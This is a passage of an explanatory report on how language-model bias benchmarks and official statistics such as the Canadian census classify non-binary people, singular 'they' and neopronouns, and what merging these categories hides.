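The paper also compares each gender with the other two combined, and Grok 4's results there (0.242, 0.042 and 0.201) fit a gap of about 0.105 between women and men, which is the gap LLaMA 8B's two figures imply. LLaMA 8B's results may have been copied into the passage on Grok 4, though the reverse is also possible. Until the paper is corrected, the size of the effect in either model is uncertain. Several other models show the same ranking, so it does not depend on these two.

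There is also a smaller inconsistency about which sentences Grok 4 favoured least. In the introduction, these are second-person plural sentences about men, at 22.9 points below the rest, and the most favoured are third-person sentences about a non-binary person, at 19.6 points above. In the results section, the largest gap is 43 points, but the least favoured are second-person plural sentences about women. Since 19.6 and 22.9 add up to 42.5, which is close to 43, both passages probably refer to the same version, with the wrong gender in one of them.

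#### What a merged class would have hidden

A three-class scheme would put "I deserve a raise" and "I, as a non-binary person, deserve a raise" in the same class unless its rules separated them. Grok 4's accuracy suggests that these are very different cases for a model. It was most accurate on the "you", "I" and "we" versions without any gender marker, and least accurate on the third-person non-binary version and two versions about mixed groups. A class that merged unmarked and non-binary versions would have averaged some of Grok 4's best results with one of its worst.

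Combining non-binary and unmarked subjects in one class could remove much of the difference in "fair" verdicts. Grok 4 judged the third-person non-binary version fair 19.6 points more often than the rest. If it judged the unmarked "I", "you", "we" and "they" versions fair about as often as the average sentence, a class combining all five versions would be only 19.6 / 5, or 3.9 points, above that average. This estimate is rough because the unmarked versions probably differ somewhat from the average, since Grok 4 was generally harsher on sentences with "you". But any merger in these proportions would reduce the gap between non-binary and unmarked subjects by four-fifths.

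### Spelling out "a non-binary person"

The words "a non-binary person" may have affected the models' answers more than the gender itself did. In the third person, Fernandes and colleagues could indicate a woman with "she" alone, as in "She deserves a raise", but the non-binary version began "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". This wording is longer and more unusual, and it draws attention to gender in a sentence about fairness. It might lead a model to treat the case as one of discrimination and favor the employee in its answer.

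The researchers offer a similar explanation. They suggest that models learned to associate non-binary people with equality and inclusion because texts about them often discuss these topics. If so, the bias might be much weaker when a text conveys a non-binary person's gender less directly.

The first-person and second-person versions are better matched because they use "as a man", "as a woman" and "as a non-binary person", but these phrases can still carry different meanings. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can sound as if the speaker deserves the raise for being a man, which most people would call unfair. With "as a non-binary person", a reader may be more likely to take the sentence as an objection to unequal treatment. The pooled results combine these sentences with the less well-matched third-person ones.

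A version with an irrelevant description, such as "They, a left-handed person, deserve a raise", would help separate these explanations. If left-handed people gained as much as non-binary people, the extra phrase would explain the gain. "She, a woman, deserves a raise" would show how much of the gap comes from stating a gender explicitly.

Other studies have used markers that are easier to compare. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. They either stated the person's gender as "male", "female" or "non-binary", or gave a first name and left the model to infer it. Claude 2 favoured non-binary people over men in both cases, but more strongly when the text stated their gender. This is only weak evidence that the words themselves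 matter, because no first name reliably shows that someone is non-binary, and the model may often have failed to infer this.

Havinga ran the version with stated genders on the six decision models. Five of them were significantly more likely to answer "yes" for a non-binary person than for a man, although the text spelled out both genders. A longer marker for non-binary people therefore cannot fully explain the difference. The average probability of "yes" differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, compared with gaps of 10 to 30 points in the fairness sentences. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute that contrast to wording alone.

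These results are also a reason not to group non-binary people with women as "everyone but men". In Perplexity's pplx-decider, one of the models Havinga tested, the advantage over men was 0.210 log-odds for non-binary people and 0.080 for women. If a man's chance of a "yes" were 50%, a non-binary person's would be about 55% and a woman's about 52%.

Shorter markers, such as pronouns after a name, give less consistent results. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) put gender-neutral first names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" on 120 real résumés. The older models they tested, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, generally rated the "they/them" candidates as the most qualified but showed no consistent hiring preference between them and men. Two models offered men higher pay than "they/them" candidates, and three offered men lower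 pay.

Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully captured the meaning of "they/them". If a model did not connect the pronouns with a non-binary person, the results would show how it treats a candidate whose gender is unspecified. The fairness sentences make the gender unmistakable, but it may carry associations of its own that also affect the results.

This objection applies less to the finding that models judge men more harshly than women. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models first-person accounts of bad behaviour that began with "I am a man" or "I am a woman", wording that doesn't suggest gender is a reason for anything. In conflicts outside intimate relationships, where only the narrator's gender changed, the models placed the full blame on men about 6 percentage points more often than on women. The study had no non-binary narrators.

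People may also disagree about whether a different response is better. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), participants compared ChatGPT's answers to prompts about a non-binary person, a woman, a man and simply "a person". Non-binary and transgender participants criticised the answers about non-binary people as stereotypical and condescending, and one objection was that they reduced a person's identity to a struggle. Some participants liked the neutrality of the "person" answers, while others felt that these answers overlooked the complexities of being non-binary.

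## Separating "they" from no pronoun at all

Singular "they", including "(they/them)" on a résumé, can mark someone as non-binary or leave their gender open. A three-class scheme puts both uses in the unspecified class, usually along with texts that have no pronoun. Some recent tests separate "they" from these texts, and others add neopronouns. These tests can reveal errors that a merged class would hide, but none can determine from "they" alone whether a person is non-binary.

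### What "they" can mean

"Sam left and took their bag" fits at least three situations. The writer may not know Sam's gender, may know that Sam is non-binary and goes by "they", or may know that Sam is a woman and see no reason to mention it. "Sam left" fits all three, but a writer who would use "she" in the next sentence could also have written it. "They" is slightly more informative than no pronoun because the writer needed a pronoun and chose neither "he" nor "she".

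Software can also produce a neutral "they". *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) presents a program that rewrites gendered sentences, so that a boy's dream of being a fireman becomes "their dream" of being a firefighter. The new sentence uses "they" for someone whose gender the original stated.

A reader has to know that "they" refers to one person before asking which of these uses applies. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this by having 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups sort 174 Reddit comments by whether "they" referred to a group, to anyone of a certain type ("any expert worth their salt") or to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the human annotators with a language background. Kimi K3 did worse when "they" referred to a specific person than when it referred to a group.

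Some comments made sense only with the rest of the thread. One writer complained that "they" kept posting on social media but would not answer an email, and only an earlier comment showed that "they" meant a single artist. Even the full thread may not show the artist's gender, and Hartmann deliberately put people of unknown gender and non-binary people in the same category. A perfect score on this test would therefore not settle the question that matters for the third class, which is whether a person is non-binary or their gender is simply unknown.

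Treating singular "they" as plural can remove a person from a text. In *FairTranslate* (2025), a small model translating into French made this error more than 80% of the time when a long passage separated the pronoun from the person's occupation.

### The rules of ProText

In many uses of language models, the model doesn't have to know what "they" means, only to leave it alone. Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026), in *ProText*, a dataset from Apple, tested whether models do so when they rewrite a text. A hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote 640 short texts, averaging 66 words, mostly in the style of messages and emails. Each text has a main character, and the researchers varied three things about that character:

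- the type of noun, which could be a name, an occupation, a title or a family term
- the noun's stereotype, which could be male ("firefighter"), female ("nurse") or neutral ("artist")
- the pronoun, which could be "he", "she", "they" or none.

One text, an offer of furniture to Leslie, repeats the name instead of using a pronoun. Another, about a remembered teacher called Miss Wren, uses "they". The researchers left out combinations such as "mom" with "he", which the writers had found confusing.

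They then defined two kinds of error. Gendering means adding a gendered pronoun that the original did not contain, and misgendering means changing a gendered word to a different gender. Applied to pronouns, the rules work like this:

| Pronoun in the original | Pronoun in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She | He | Misgendering |
| None | She | Gendering |
| They | She | Gendering |
| They | None | Allowed |
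| She | They | Allowed |

The written rule classifies the third row as gendering, but the paper also describes an example of it as misgendering. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the model has guessed a gender if the original writer did not know it, but has used the wrong pronoun if "they" is the person's own.

ProText can count the change as an error without settling this question, because keeping "they" would have been right either way. A scheme that sorts people into genders has to settle it.

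The rules distinguish "they" from no pronoun in the original text but allow either in the rewrite. A model that removed every "they" from a text about a non-binary person would pass, even though it might have removed the only indication of that person's gender.

ProText also allows changing "she" to "they". In a blog post about the dataset, Kotek wrote that the team had "agonized quite a bit" over this rule. The team acknowledges in a footnote that calling someone "they" can be misgendering if the person has stated a preference for a gendered pronoun, and that this is a known slight against transgender people. They kept the simpler rule because no text in ProText includes such a stated preference.

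### What two models did with the texts

In April 2025, the team had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text twice, once as journalism and once as humour. Where the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the character less than 5% of the time. Where it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", usually following the stereotype of the noun, with "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. For neutral nouns, they chose "he" more often than "she".

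ProText was designed to separate "they" from no pronoun, but the published analysis makes little use of this distinction. One chart shows error rates by pronoun condition, but the text never compares "they" with no pronoun and describes both as lacking explicit gender cues. A second chart, which shows how gendering varied with the noun's stereotype, combines the two as "they/none". Because they were combined during analysis, anyone with the labelled rewrites could separate them again.

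Such a merger can hide differences between models, as an invented example shows. Among the texts about names and occupations, 105 use "they" and 95 use no pronoun. Suppose one model adds "he" or "she" to 20% of the "they" texts and 60% of those without a pronoun, and another does the opposite. The first mostly adds a pronoun where the text has none, while the second mostly overrides the pronoun it was given, which is the more serious fault if that pronoun belongs to a non-binary person. Their merged error rates would be 39% and 41%, so a developer who saw only those rates would conclude that the two models behave alike.

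The distinction matters most for titles and family terms, where the models made the most errors. One message referred to a Mrs. Thompson as "they", and GPT-4o's rewrite used "she" everywhere except in a quotation, where it kept "they". If the message had used no pronoun, it would have been natural to infer "she" from "Mrs." Few people would call it a mistake to refer to somebody's husband as "he", either. The rule against adding pronouns seems to count all of these cases as errors. Some of the high error rate for titles and family terms may therefore come from harmless rewrites of texts without pronouns. Separate figures for texts that use "they" and texts with no pronoun would show how much.

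ProText's word lists also merge two kinds of title by classing "Mx." as neutral, together with "Dr.", "Prof." and "Rev." A doctor's title doesn't indicate gender, whereas people choose "Mx." specifically as an alternative to "Mr." and "Ms.", and some of them are non-binary. The dataset thus separates "they" from the absence of a pronoun but doesn't make the equivalent distinction among titles.

Some rewrites that the rules allow also show a bias. Gemini changed "he" to a neutral pronoun for a male florist and a male hairdresser. The researchers saw such changes only where the pronoun went against the stereotype of the job or the job had no strong stereotype, and found none for a man in a typically male job. The examples are few, but a score that treats every "they" as acceptable would not show this pattern.

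Gemini also sometimes turned one person into several. A roofer who was "they" in the original became "these guys", and a neighbour called Mr. Jackson became "the Jacksons".

Both models are old by late 2026, and the rates may no longer hold. Kotek reports that reviewers asked for more models and prompts, but expects they would only produce similar results. That is doubtful, because models have differed greatly on other pronoun tests.

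### Eleven pronoun groups in one score

The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index, which Shan and colleagues published in 2025, covers far more pronouns than ProText. Its eleven groups are "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns, such as "xe", "ze" and "thon". The researchers tested 22 models, most of the commercial ones in mid-2024 and a few newer ones in May 2025. For each model, they averaged seven scores between 0 and 1.

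The first score, pronoun recognition, measures whether a model uses the same pronoun when it continues a sentence that already contains one. Four others test whether changing the pronoun in a prompt changes the sentiment, toxicity or meaning of the answer, or the model's accuracy on maths problems. The last two depend on how evenly the model distributes its pronouns when it continues sentences such as "My friend is a doctor".

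Three models have the same index despite quite different results:

| Score | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun recognition | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Stable sentiment | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Stable toxicity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Stable meaning | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Even pronouns, traits and hobbies | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Even pronouns, occupations | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
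| Stable maths accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| **Index** | **0.67** | **0.67** | **0.67** |

A non-binary user who wants a model to respect their pronouns would care most about the first row, where Claude 4 is well ahead of Gemini. The index doesn't show this lead because Gemini did better on meaning and occupations.

The recognition score is itself a merger of eleven accuracies:

recognition = 1 / (1 + standard deviation / mean)

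Dividing by the mean makes this a measure only of how even a model's accuracy is across groups. A model that got every group right 10% of the time would have a standard deviation of zero and a perfect score. The effect is smaller in the published results, where Zephyr had a lower average accuracy than GPT-2 (0.19 against 0.22) but a higher recognition score (0.40 against 0.27).

"They" has little influence on the index. If a model were 90% accurate on all eleven groups, its recognition score would be 1. If its accuracy on "they" then fell to zero, its recognition score would drop to 0.76, but the index would fall by only about 0.03, half the published gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.

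#### When leaving out the pronoun is a failure

The recognition test counts an answer with no pronoun as a failure, whereas ProText would allow it. For example, if the prompt uses "emself" for an auditor, a model that continues without any pronoun fails. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote no pronoun in almost half its answers, which explains much of its low recognition score.

Shan and colleagues concede that avoiding pronouns can be beneficial, but they wanted to know whether models could use them. They chart omissions separately from replacements, such as "he" for "ze". This distinction is useful because only a replacement misgenders someone, but the accuracy figures that go into the index count both as errors.

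#### "They" as a sign of non-binary representation

The researchers excluded "they" from the two scores for even pronoun use, explaining that most models produce it so often that it would skew the results. Yet the researchers describe "they" as rare in their detailed results, which do include it. It seldom exceeded 30% of the pronouns in answers about traits and hobbies, or 10% in those about occupations. The researchers interpret this rarity as underrepresentation of non-binary identities.

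That interpretation treats every "they" as non-binary. But "they" is also the ordinary pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown, such as the friend in "My friend is a doctor". A model that always used "they" in such cases might just be leaving the gender unspecified, without ever portraying anyone as non-binary.

The exclusion also makes the scores hard to interpret. For each prompt, the formula starts at 1 and subtracts the squared difference between each pronoun's share and an equal share. A perfect score would require a model to call the friend "thon" as often as "she". No model used a neopronoun without being prompted, so with "they" excluded, only "he" and "she" remain. With ten groups, the formula then gives 0.10 to a model that always chooses the same one and 0.60 to a model that splits them evenly. The published scores run from 0.08 to 0.72, so the actual calculation must have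 differed from the description. Perhaps "they" was included after all, but this would explain only the high scores.

### When the text states the pronoun

A test can remove most of the ambiguity by telling the model which pronoun a person uses. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) introduced a test in which each item states a person's pronouns, then gives a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. Models at that time were right 34.2% of the time for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns.

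*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five newer models in July 2025. The last column below averages the separate results for the eight neopronouns.

| Accuracy without examples | He | She | They | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 73.9% |
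| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |

The best models had largely solved this task, and Claude 4 did even better with "they" and neopronouns than with "he". The two Qwen models differed sharply on "they". Qwen2.5 did better on "they" than on any other pronoun, while Qwen-Turbo scored about 24 points lower on it than on "he" and "she". "They" needs its own column because averaging it with the neopronouns would have made the two models look more alike than they are.

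DeepSeek-V3 did badly on everything, including "she", so its results are poor evidence of bias against non-binary people. Tang and colleagues suggest it saw too little English in training. The task's format seems a more likely cause, since adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on "they" from 24.0% to 99.7%.

Worked examples raised Qwen2.5's overall accuracy from 78.1% to 92.5%, but its accuracy on "he" fell from 87.3% to 80.3%, a decline that the overall figure does not show. Three other models also got worse at "he" when given examples.

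Claude 4 did much worse in Shan and colleagues' recognition test, averaging 75% accuracy over the same eleven pronouns. That test required it to pick up the pronoun from the sentence and let it write a continuation without one, whereas here the text stated the pronoun and the model had to fill a blank. High accuracy at filling blanks therefore doesn't show that a model will keep using someone's pronouns in ordinary writing.

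#### From pronoun back to gender

Tang and colleagues added a task in the opposite direction. The model reads a sentence about someone called Alex, such as "Xe cried loudly and often", and has to classify Alex as male, female or non-binary. The correct answer is male for "he", female for "she" and non-binary for any neopronoun. GPT-4o was right 99.2% of the time.

None of the 19,800 items includes "they", although the paper's introduction names it as one of the pronouns from which models should infer identity. Including it would have been difficult because "they" fits all three answers and there was no option for "impossible to tell".

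The same objection applies, less strongly, to the pronouns the task does include. Some non-binary people use "he" or "she", and a neopronoun does not prove that someone is non-binary. Claude 4 was right only 41.7% of the time when a person with a female name was called "he". The paper does not report which wrong answers the model gave. If it often chose "non-binary", those answers were scored as wrong but could be true of a real person.

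#### Neopronouns as a third group

Neopronouns have one advantage over "they" for testing how models treat non-binary people, since hardly anyone uses neopronouns for a stranger whose gender they don't know. Shrestha and colleagues compared neopronouns with male and female words in older models and also ran a small trial on Llama 3.1-8B. The trial showed no significant bias between male and female words but a medium to large bias against neopronouns on every trait.

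The comparison is uneven because it sets five rare pronouns against 94 pairs of mostly familiar words like "father" and "mother". A model may score "xe" low because the word seldom appears anywhere in its training data. The method adjusts for how probable a word is without the trait, but this may not remove the whole effect of rarity. A bias against neopronouns also may not extend to non-binary people who use "they" or "she".

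### The cost of finer classes

Each pronoun added to a test brings five forms to check, such as "they", "them", "their", "theirs" and "themself", and a model may handle some forms correctly but not others. Averaged over all eleven pronouns, Qwen-Turbo filled in forms like "they" correctly 91.2% of the time but forms like "theirs" only 34.2% of the time. A test that used only the first form would have missed this difference. The original MISGENDERED test combined every form with ten sentence patterns and many names, which produced over 3.8 million items.

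Software can generate items like these, but natural texts need human writers. Dividing ProText's 640 texts by noun, stereotype and pronoun leaves small groups. Only ten texts have a typically male name and no pronoun, and 15 have such a name with "they". With two models and two prompts, ten texts produce 40 rewrites, but the four rewrites of each text are likely to resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 40 independent rewrites would.

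The labels are also harder to assign. Kotek and colleagues used a program to identify the pronouns in each rewrite, then checked all of its labels by hand. When the program found no pronoun for the main character, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 89% when it found "they". The researchers attribute its errors on the no-pronoun texts to the second characters that writers often added. Relying on the program alone would have produced the least reliable figures for one of the two classes that ProText was designed to separate.

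None of the participating writers used neopronouns, and the researchers did not want to ask people to write with unfamiliar words. The researchers consulted eight people who did use neopronouns, and they confirmed that automatically replacing "they" with neopronouns would work.

This would produce readable texts but also change what they test. In a message about a roofer, "they" may mean only that the writer never learned the roofer's gender, while "xe" almost certainly means that the writer knows the roofer's pronoun. If a model did worse with "xe", the cause could be the rare word or the different situation, and comparing these two versions alone would not show which.

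Adding a fourth label for "they" therefore makes a scheme describe wording more accurately, but the scheme still does not record gender. To learn how models treat non-binary people, researchers would also need to record whether the text states the person's gender and whether the pronoun is the person's own or the writer's choice. They could then compare a person described as non-binary who uses "they" with one who uses "she", and both with a stranger whom the writer calls "they". Neither ProText nor the two tests with eleven pronouns includes this comparison.

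## Surveys and official statistics with two published categories

When someone writes "non-binary" on a census form, the statistical office knows their gender, unlike an annotator looking at a photograph. Offices that still publish most results for two categories usually give one of three reasons: non-binary people are few, so estimates about them are imprecise; readers of a detailed table might recognise them; or the population figures that researchers use to correct a sample, or as a comparison for their results, often count only women and men.

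### How Canada distributes non-binary people

In May 2021, the Canadian census asked for each person's sex at birth and then for their gender. The answers to the gender question were "male", "female" and a blank space for specifying another gender. Statistics Canada's *Age, Sex at Birth and Gender Reference Guide* (2022) gives these counts:

| Gender | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Men, including transgender men | 18,204,080 | 49.21% |
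| Women, including transgender women | 18,741,175 | 50.66% |
| Non-binary persons | 46,725 | 0.13% |

Some people's answers came from another member of their household, such as a parent, who had to give the gender they thought the person would choose.

Most of the published tables use only two categories, "Men+" and "Women+", with the plus sign showing that each includes some non-binary people. Girard and Ménard (2025), who work at Statistics Canada, explain in *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information* how the agency assigns non-binary people to these categories at random. In their invented example, a region has 40 men, 3 non-binary people and, judging by their percentages, 75 women. Men are 34.8% of the men and women, so each non-binary person has a 34.8% chance of being assigned to Men+. In their run, two of the three were, which produced totals of 42 Men+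 and 76 Women+. Another run could have assigned none, one or all three to Men+.

Girard and Ménard rule out using sex at birth to predict how many non-binary people would have ticked "male" on an older form. It would make the prediction more accurate, but they consider it "more prudent and respectful" to do without this information.

Randomly assigning non-binary people to the two published categories prevents readers from finding their number by subtraction. Suppose the office published the region's total of 118, the 40 men and the 75 women, and left the non-binary figure blank. Readers could work out that the missing number was 3. To prevent this, the office would have to hide a second figure, perhaps the number of women, and readers would lose information about 75 people. A table with 42 and 76 in the two categories still adds up to 118 and doesn't reveal whether any non-binary people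 live there.

The categories are merged at analysis, because the original file keeps all three. Approved researchers can see both versions in secure data centres, but they may publish only one and may not create their own two-category version. These rules prevent a reader from comparing, for example, 40 men with 42 Men+ and working out that two non-binary people were counted in Men+.

### What the privacy reason covers

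The Statistics Act obliges Statistics Canada to protect respondents, and *Balancing the Protection of Confidentiality with the Needs for Disaggregated Census Data* (2022) says the agency will never release anything that identifies a person or their characteristics. If a village has one non-binary resident, a table of income by gender would reveal that person's income to the neighbours. Girard and Ménard add that transgender and non-binary people face a higher risk of violence, so exposure could harm them more than it would most people.

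The office therefore sets minimum populations for publishing detailed gender, listed in Statistics Canada's *2021 Census population thresholds for detailed gender* (2022). The last column below multiplies each minimum by the national share of non-binary people.

| Minimum population | What the office can publish | Expected non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Gender alone | 6 |
| 50,000 | Gender with one or two other characteristics | 63 |
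| 100,000 | Gender with three to five other characteristics | 126 |

These limits don't look excessive, because dividing 126 people among ten age groups and five income bands gives 50 cells averaging about 2.5 people each.

The office also rounds each count at random to a nearby multiple of five, but rounding alone is not a complete defence. *Random (Un)rounding* (2023) reports that it is sometimes possible to infer the original counts in the 2021 census, although the researchers did not expose information about any individual. In an invented example of how this might work, a table gives two groups of 10 and a total of 30, each rounded separately. Each group can have at most 14 people, so the real total is at most 28. It must also be at least 26 to round to 30. Each group therefore has between 12 and 14 people, rather than the 6 to 14 that the rounded figure alone would allow.

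Privacy is a good reason for merging in small places and finely divided tables, but not in a simple national table, where 46,725 people are in no danger of being recognised. Statistics Canada's *2021 Census gender note* (2022) describes the merger as "sometimes necessary", but the reference guide makes it the standard for nearly all tables. Girard and Ménard acknowledge that their similar recommendations for surveys are "quite strict" and may loosen, and note that the office was once just as cautious about same-sex couples.

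Some readers won't notice the merger. Girard and Ménard recommend writing "Men+" and "Women+" in charts but "men" and "women" in the accompanying text, for readability. A journalist who quotes the text will report a figure for women that includes some non-binary people, without indicating that it does.

### Two mixed categories or one

Canada could instead have put everyone not recorded as a man or a woman into an unspecified class. That would have kept non-binary people together but mixed them with people whose answers were missing. The non-response rate for the gender question was 4.0%, or about 1.5 million people, so non-binary people would have made up about 3% of the class.

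Statistics Canada treats missing answers and non-binary answers differently. It first fills in missing answers by copying them from similar people or households nearby, and the copied answer can be any of the three genders. It then randomly distributes the non-binary records between the two published categories, which deliberately changes known answers rather than estimating unknown ones. Girard and Ménard insist on this distinction because some survey staff had confused the two steps.

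Dividing non-binary people between Men+ and Women+ barely changes the statistics for either category, because they make up only about 0.13% of each in the census. In a 2018 housing survey, 29% of non-binary people lived in homes that needed major repairs, compared with 7% of men and women, according to Statistics Canada's *Canada is the first country to provide census data* (2022). With the census shares, the rate for Men+ would be 7.03%, which hides the 22-point gap. A third class made up mostly of missing answers would also hide it, since the rate for that class would be about 7.7% if the people who left the question blank had the same housing conditions as everyone else.

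Separate figures for non-binary people have shown other gaps. Among university and college researchers in 2019, 41% of non-binary people reported unfair treatment or discrimination, compared with 20% of women and 11% of men. Some such differences are due to factors other than gender, such as age. Non-binary Canadians aged 15 and over were 30 years old on average in 2021, compared with 48 for the whole population in that age range. Rauh, Ménard and colleagues adjusted for age in *Socioeconomic outcomes of transgender and non-binary people in Canada*, a study of poverty and earnings based on the 2021 census. They could do this only because they had kept the groups separate.

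Including non-binary people in the two published categories can also noticeably change the figures for women and men when an outcome is very rare, even though the group is too small to matter for common outcomes. If something happens to 10 in 100,000 women and 1% of non-binary people, the rate for Women+ would be about 11.2 in 100,000, or 12% higher than the rate for women.

### Ten respondents and four hundred

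A survey has a problem that a full count does not, because chance determines who is in it. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of people. The table applies the formula to a rate of 50%. Its last column shows how many people a survey would have to reach to find n non-binary respondents if they made up 0.14% of the population, as they do among Canadians aged 15 and over.

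| Non-binary respondents | Margin of error | Total sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 7,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 71,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 286,000 |

With ten respondents, a measured poverty rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%. The margin-of-error formula is also unreliable for small groups. If none of the ten were poor, it would give a margin of zero, although a true rate of 31% would still produce a sample with no poor respondents about one time in forty.

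An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people would include one or two non-binary respondents, too few for a useful estimate by any method of analysis. Canadian officials considered adding a non-binary category to the monthly unemployment figures, which come from a much larger survey, but decided that the group was still too small for reliable results, according to a government briefing note reported by the Western Standard. A footnote to a Statistics Canada jobs table from March 2026 shows that the agency was still distributing non-binary people between the Men+ and Women+ categories.

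This reason doesn't apply to national results from the census. A quarter of Canadian households receive a longer form with questions on subjects such as income. That sample should contain roughly 10,000 non-binary people aged 15 and over, enough for a margin of error of about one percentage point.

*Taking gender into account*, from the Institut de la statistique du Québec, states that precise and confidential figures on non-binary people require very large samples. When the institute can't produce such figures, it distributes non-binary respondents at random between the two categories, as the federal office does. This rule limits the merger to cases where it is needed, whereas a general default also applies when precise and confidential figures are possible.

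### Getting more precise results

**Oversampling** means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would produce. There is no list of non-binary people to sample from, so a survey has to screen many other people or look where non-binary people are more common. Non-binary people made up 0.45% of residents aged 15 and over in the downtowns of Canada's large cities, three times the national share. Reaching 400 of them would take about 89,000 interviews there, compared with 286,000 nationally. But only 15.5% of non-binary Canadians live in those downtowns, and their lives may differ from those of non-binary people elsewhere.

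A survey could recruit 200 people downtown and 200 elsewhere, then give the downtown answers less weight. Unequal weights reduce precision. By a standard approximation, these 400 people would provide as much information as an equally weighted sample of 271, so the margin of error would be ±6 points rather than ±5.

Open recruitment is cheaper, and Trans PULSE Canada, a community survey, used it to reach close to 3,000 transgender and non-binary people in 2019. But people who choose to take part may differ from those who don't, and the margin of error does not account for this. In Statistics Canada's open online survey during the pandemic, 68% of non-binary participants reported fair or poor mental health, compared with 26% of women and 21% of men. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but it describes only the participants.

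Pooling several years of data avoids screening. Five annual surveys with 80 non-binary respondents each would reach 400 in total, provided they were different people. Surveys that interview the same households several times gain less from pooling, because some of the responses come from the same people. The questions also have to stay the same from year to year. The result is an average for the whole period, so a rate that rose steadily from 30% to 50% would appear as 40%.

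Statistics Canada also pooled transgender and non-binary people in its 2018 safety survey, which reported that 65% of them had fair or poor mental health, compared with 11% of others. The combined figure is more reliable than separate ones would be, but it does not show whether transgender and non-binary people differ from each other.

Publishing the count with its interval takes almost no effort and lets readers judge the result for themselves, but it can conflict with privacy. Reporting "three of seven" is honest, but it is also the most revealing way to describe a tiny group, especially if colleagues or neighbours know who took part. Some readers will also quote the 43% and ignore an interval that covers most of the scale.

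### Weighting a sample to two sexes

Even a survey with enough non-binary respondents may have no population figure to match them to. Women tend to answer surveys more often than men, so researchers weight the answers to match the population. If women are 60% of the respondents but 51% of the population, each woman's answers get a weight of 0.51 / 0.60, or 0.85. The US census records only male and female, so it provides no population share for calculating the weight of non-binary respondents.

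Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *He, she, they*, compare the possible solutions:

| Option | Procedure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Impute sex | Assign each non-binary respondent to male or female, by chance, with a model, or all to female | Overrides the answer that the person gave |
| Impute gender | Divide the population's two sexes into three genders, using an outside estimate | Needs a good estimate |
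| Drop | Remove non-binary respondents before weighting | Leaves no result for them |

Kennedy and colleagues argue that imputing sex looks like misgendering, even if a statistician means it as a prediction of how someone would answer the census and not as a claim about their gender, because neither respondents nor readers can be expected to see it that way. The case for grouping non-binary people with women is that neither group benefits from being seen as men, so their outcomes may be similar. This assumption can be tested, and results from language models show that it can fail in that setting.

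Dropping respondents avoids assigning them a sex, but it discards answers they spent time giving. Dividing the population figures instead does not label any respondent, and it comes close to labelling a real person only when a population cell contains just one or two people.

#### What the simulation found

Kennedy and colleagues simulated a population of 49% men, 49% women and 2% non-binary people, and repeatedly drew samples of 500 from it. In the main scenario, an outcome averaged 10 for men, −10 for women and 0 for non-binary people. The researchers varied whether none, half or all of the non-binary people would answer "male" to a census question on sex. They tried seven versions of the options above, using both ordinary weights and a statistical model.

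Imputing sex or gender with a model gave estimates of the population average that were correct on average. Dropping non-binary people from the sample caused some error when they would all have given the same answer to the sex question. For example, if they would all answer "male", the census counts 51% males and 49% females. A sample without them, weighted to those shares, gives 0.51 × 10 − 0.49 × 10 = 0.2, while the true average is 0. The error is 1% of the gap between men and women, and it would be smaller with Canada's non-binary share in place of the 2% used here.

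The choice of method mattered more for results by sex. Imputing respondents' sex with a model and then using ordinary weights produced considerable bias, which Kennedy and colleagues attribute to poor predictions. For results by gender, the methods gave similar averages, but dropping non-binary people left no figure for them.

The simulated uncertainty ranges may be unreliable, because the paper gives the outcome's standard deviation as 1 in one place and 4 in another.

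#### Seven people in New York

The researchers then applied two of the methods to the Poverty Tracker, a survey of New Yorkers, in which 7 of 1,492 respondents were neither male nor female. Imputing gender in the population gave a poverty rate of 23.55%, and dropping the seven gave 23.65%, each with a standard error of more than 1.7 points. A large difference was unlikely because the seven made up only 0.5% of the sample. Even if all of them had been poor instead of none, the overall rate would have changed by only about half a point.

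For severe hardship, the paper's text gives 32.76% and 32.74%, but its table gives 33.62% and 33.93%. The table is probably right, at least for the version without the seven, because its overall rate fits the separate rates for women and men. If so, the methods differ by 0.31 points, which is more than the hundredths of a point the paper describes but still well within the margin of error.

There was little statistical reason to prefer either method, so the team chose on ethical grounds to impute gender in the population. They could then calculate an estimate for the non-binary group, but did not publish it because seven people might be identifiable. They had no good local figure for the non-binary share of the population, so they assumed it matched the 0.5% in their sample. This assumption keeps the group in the results but cannot correct for non-binary people being more or less willing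 than others to respond.
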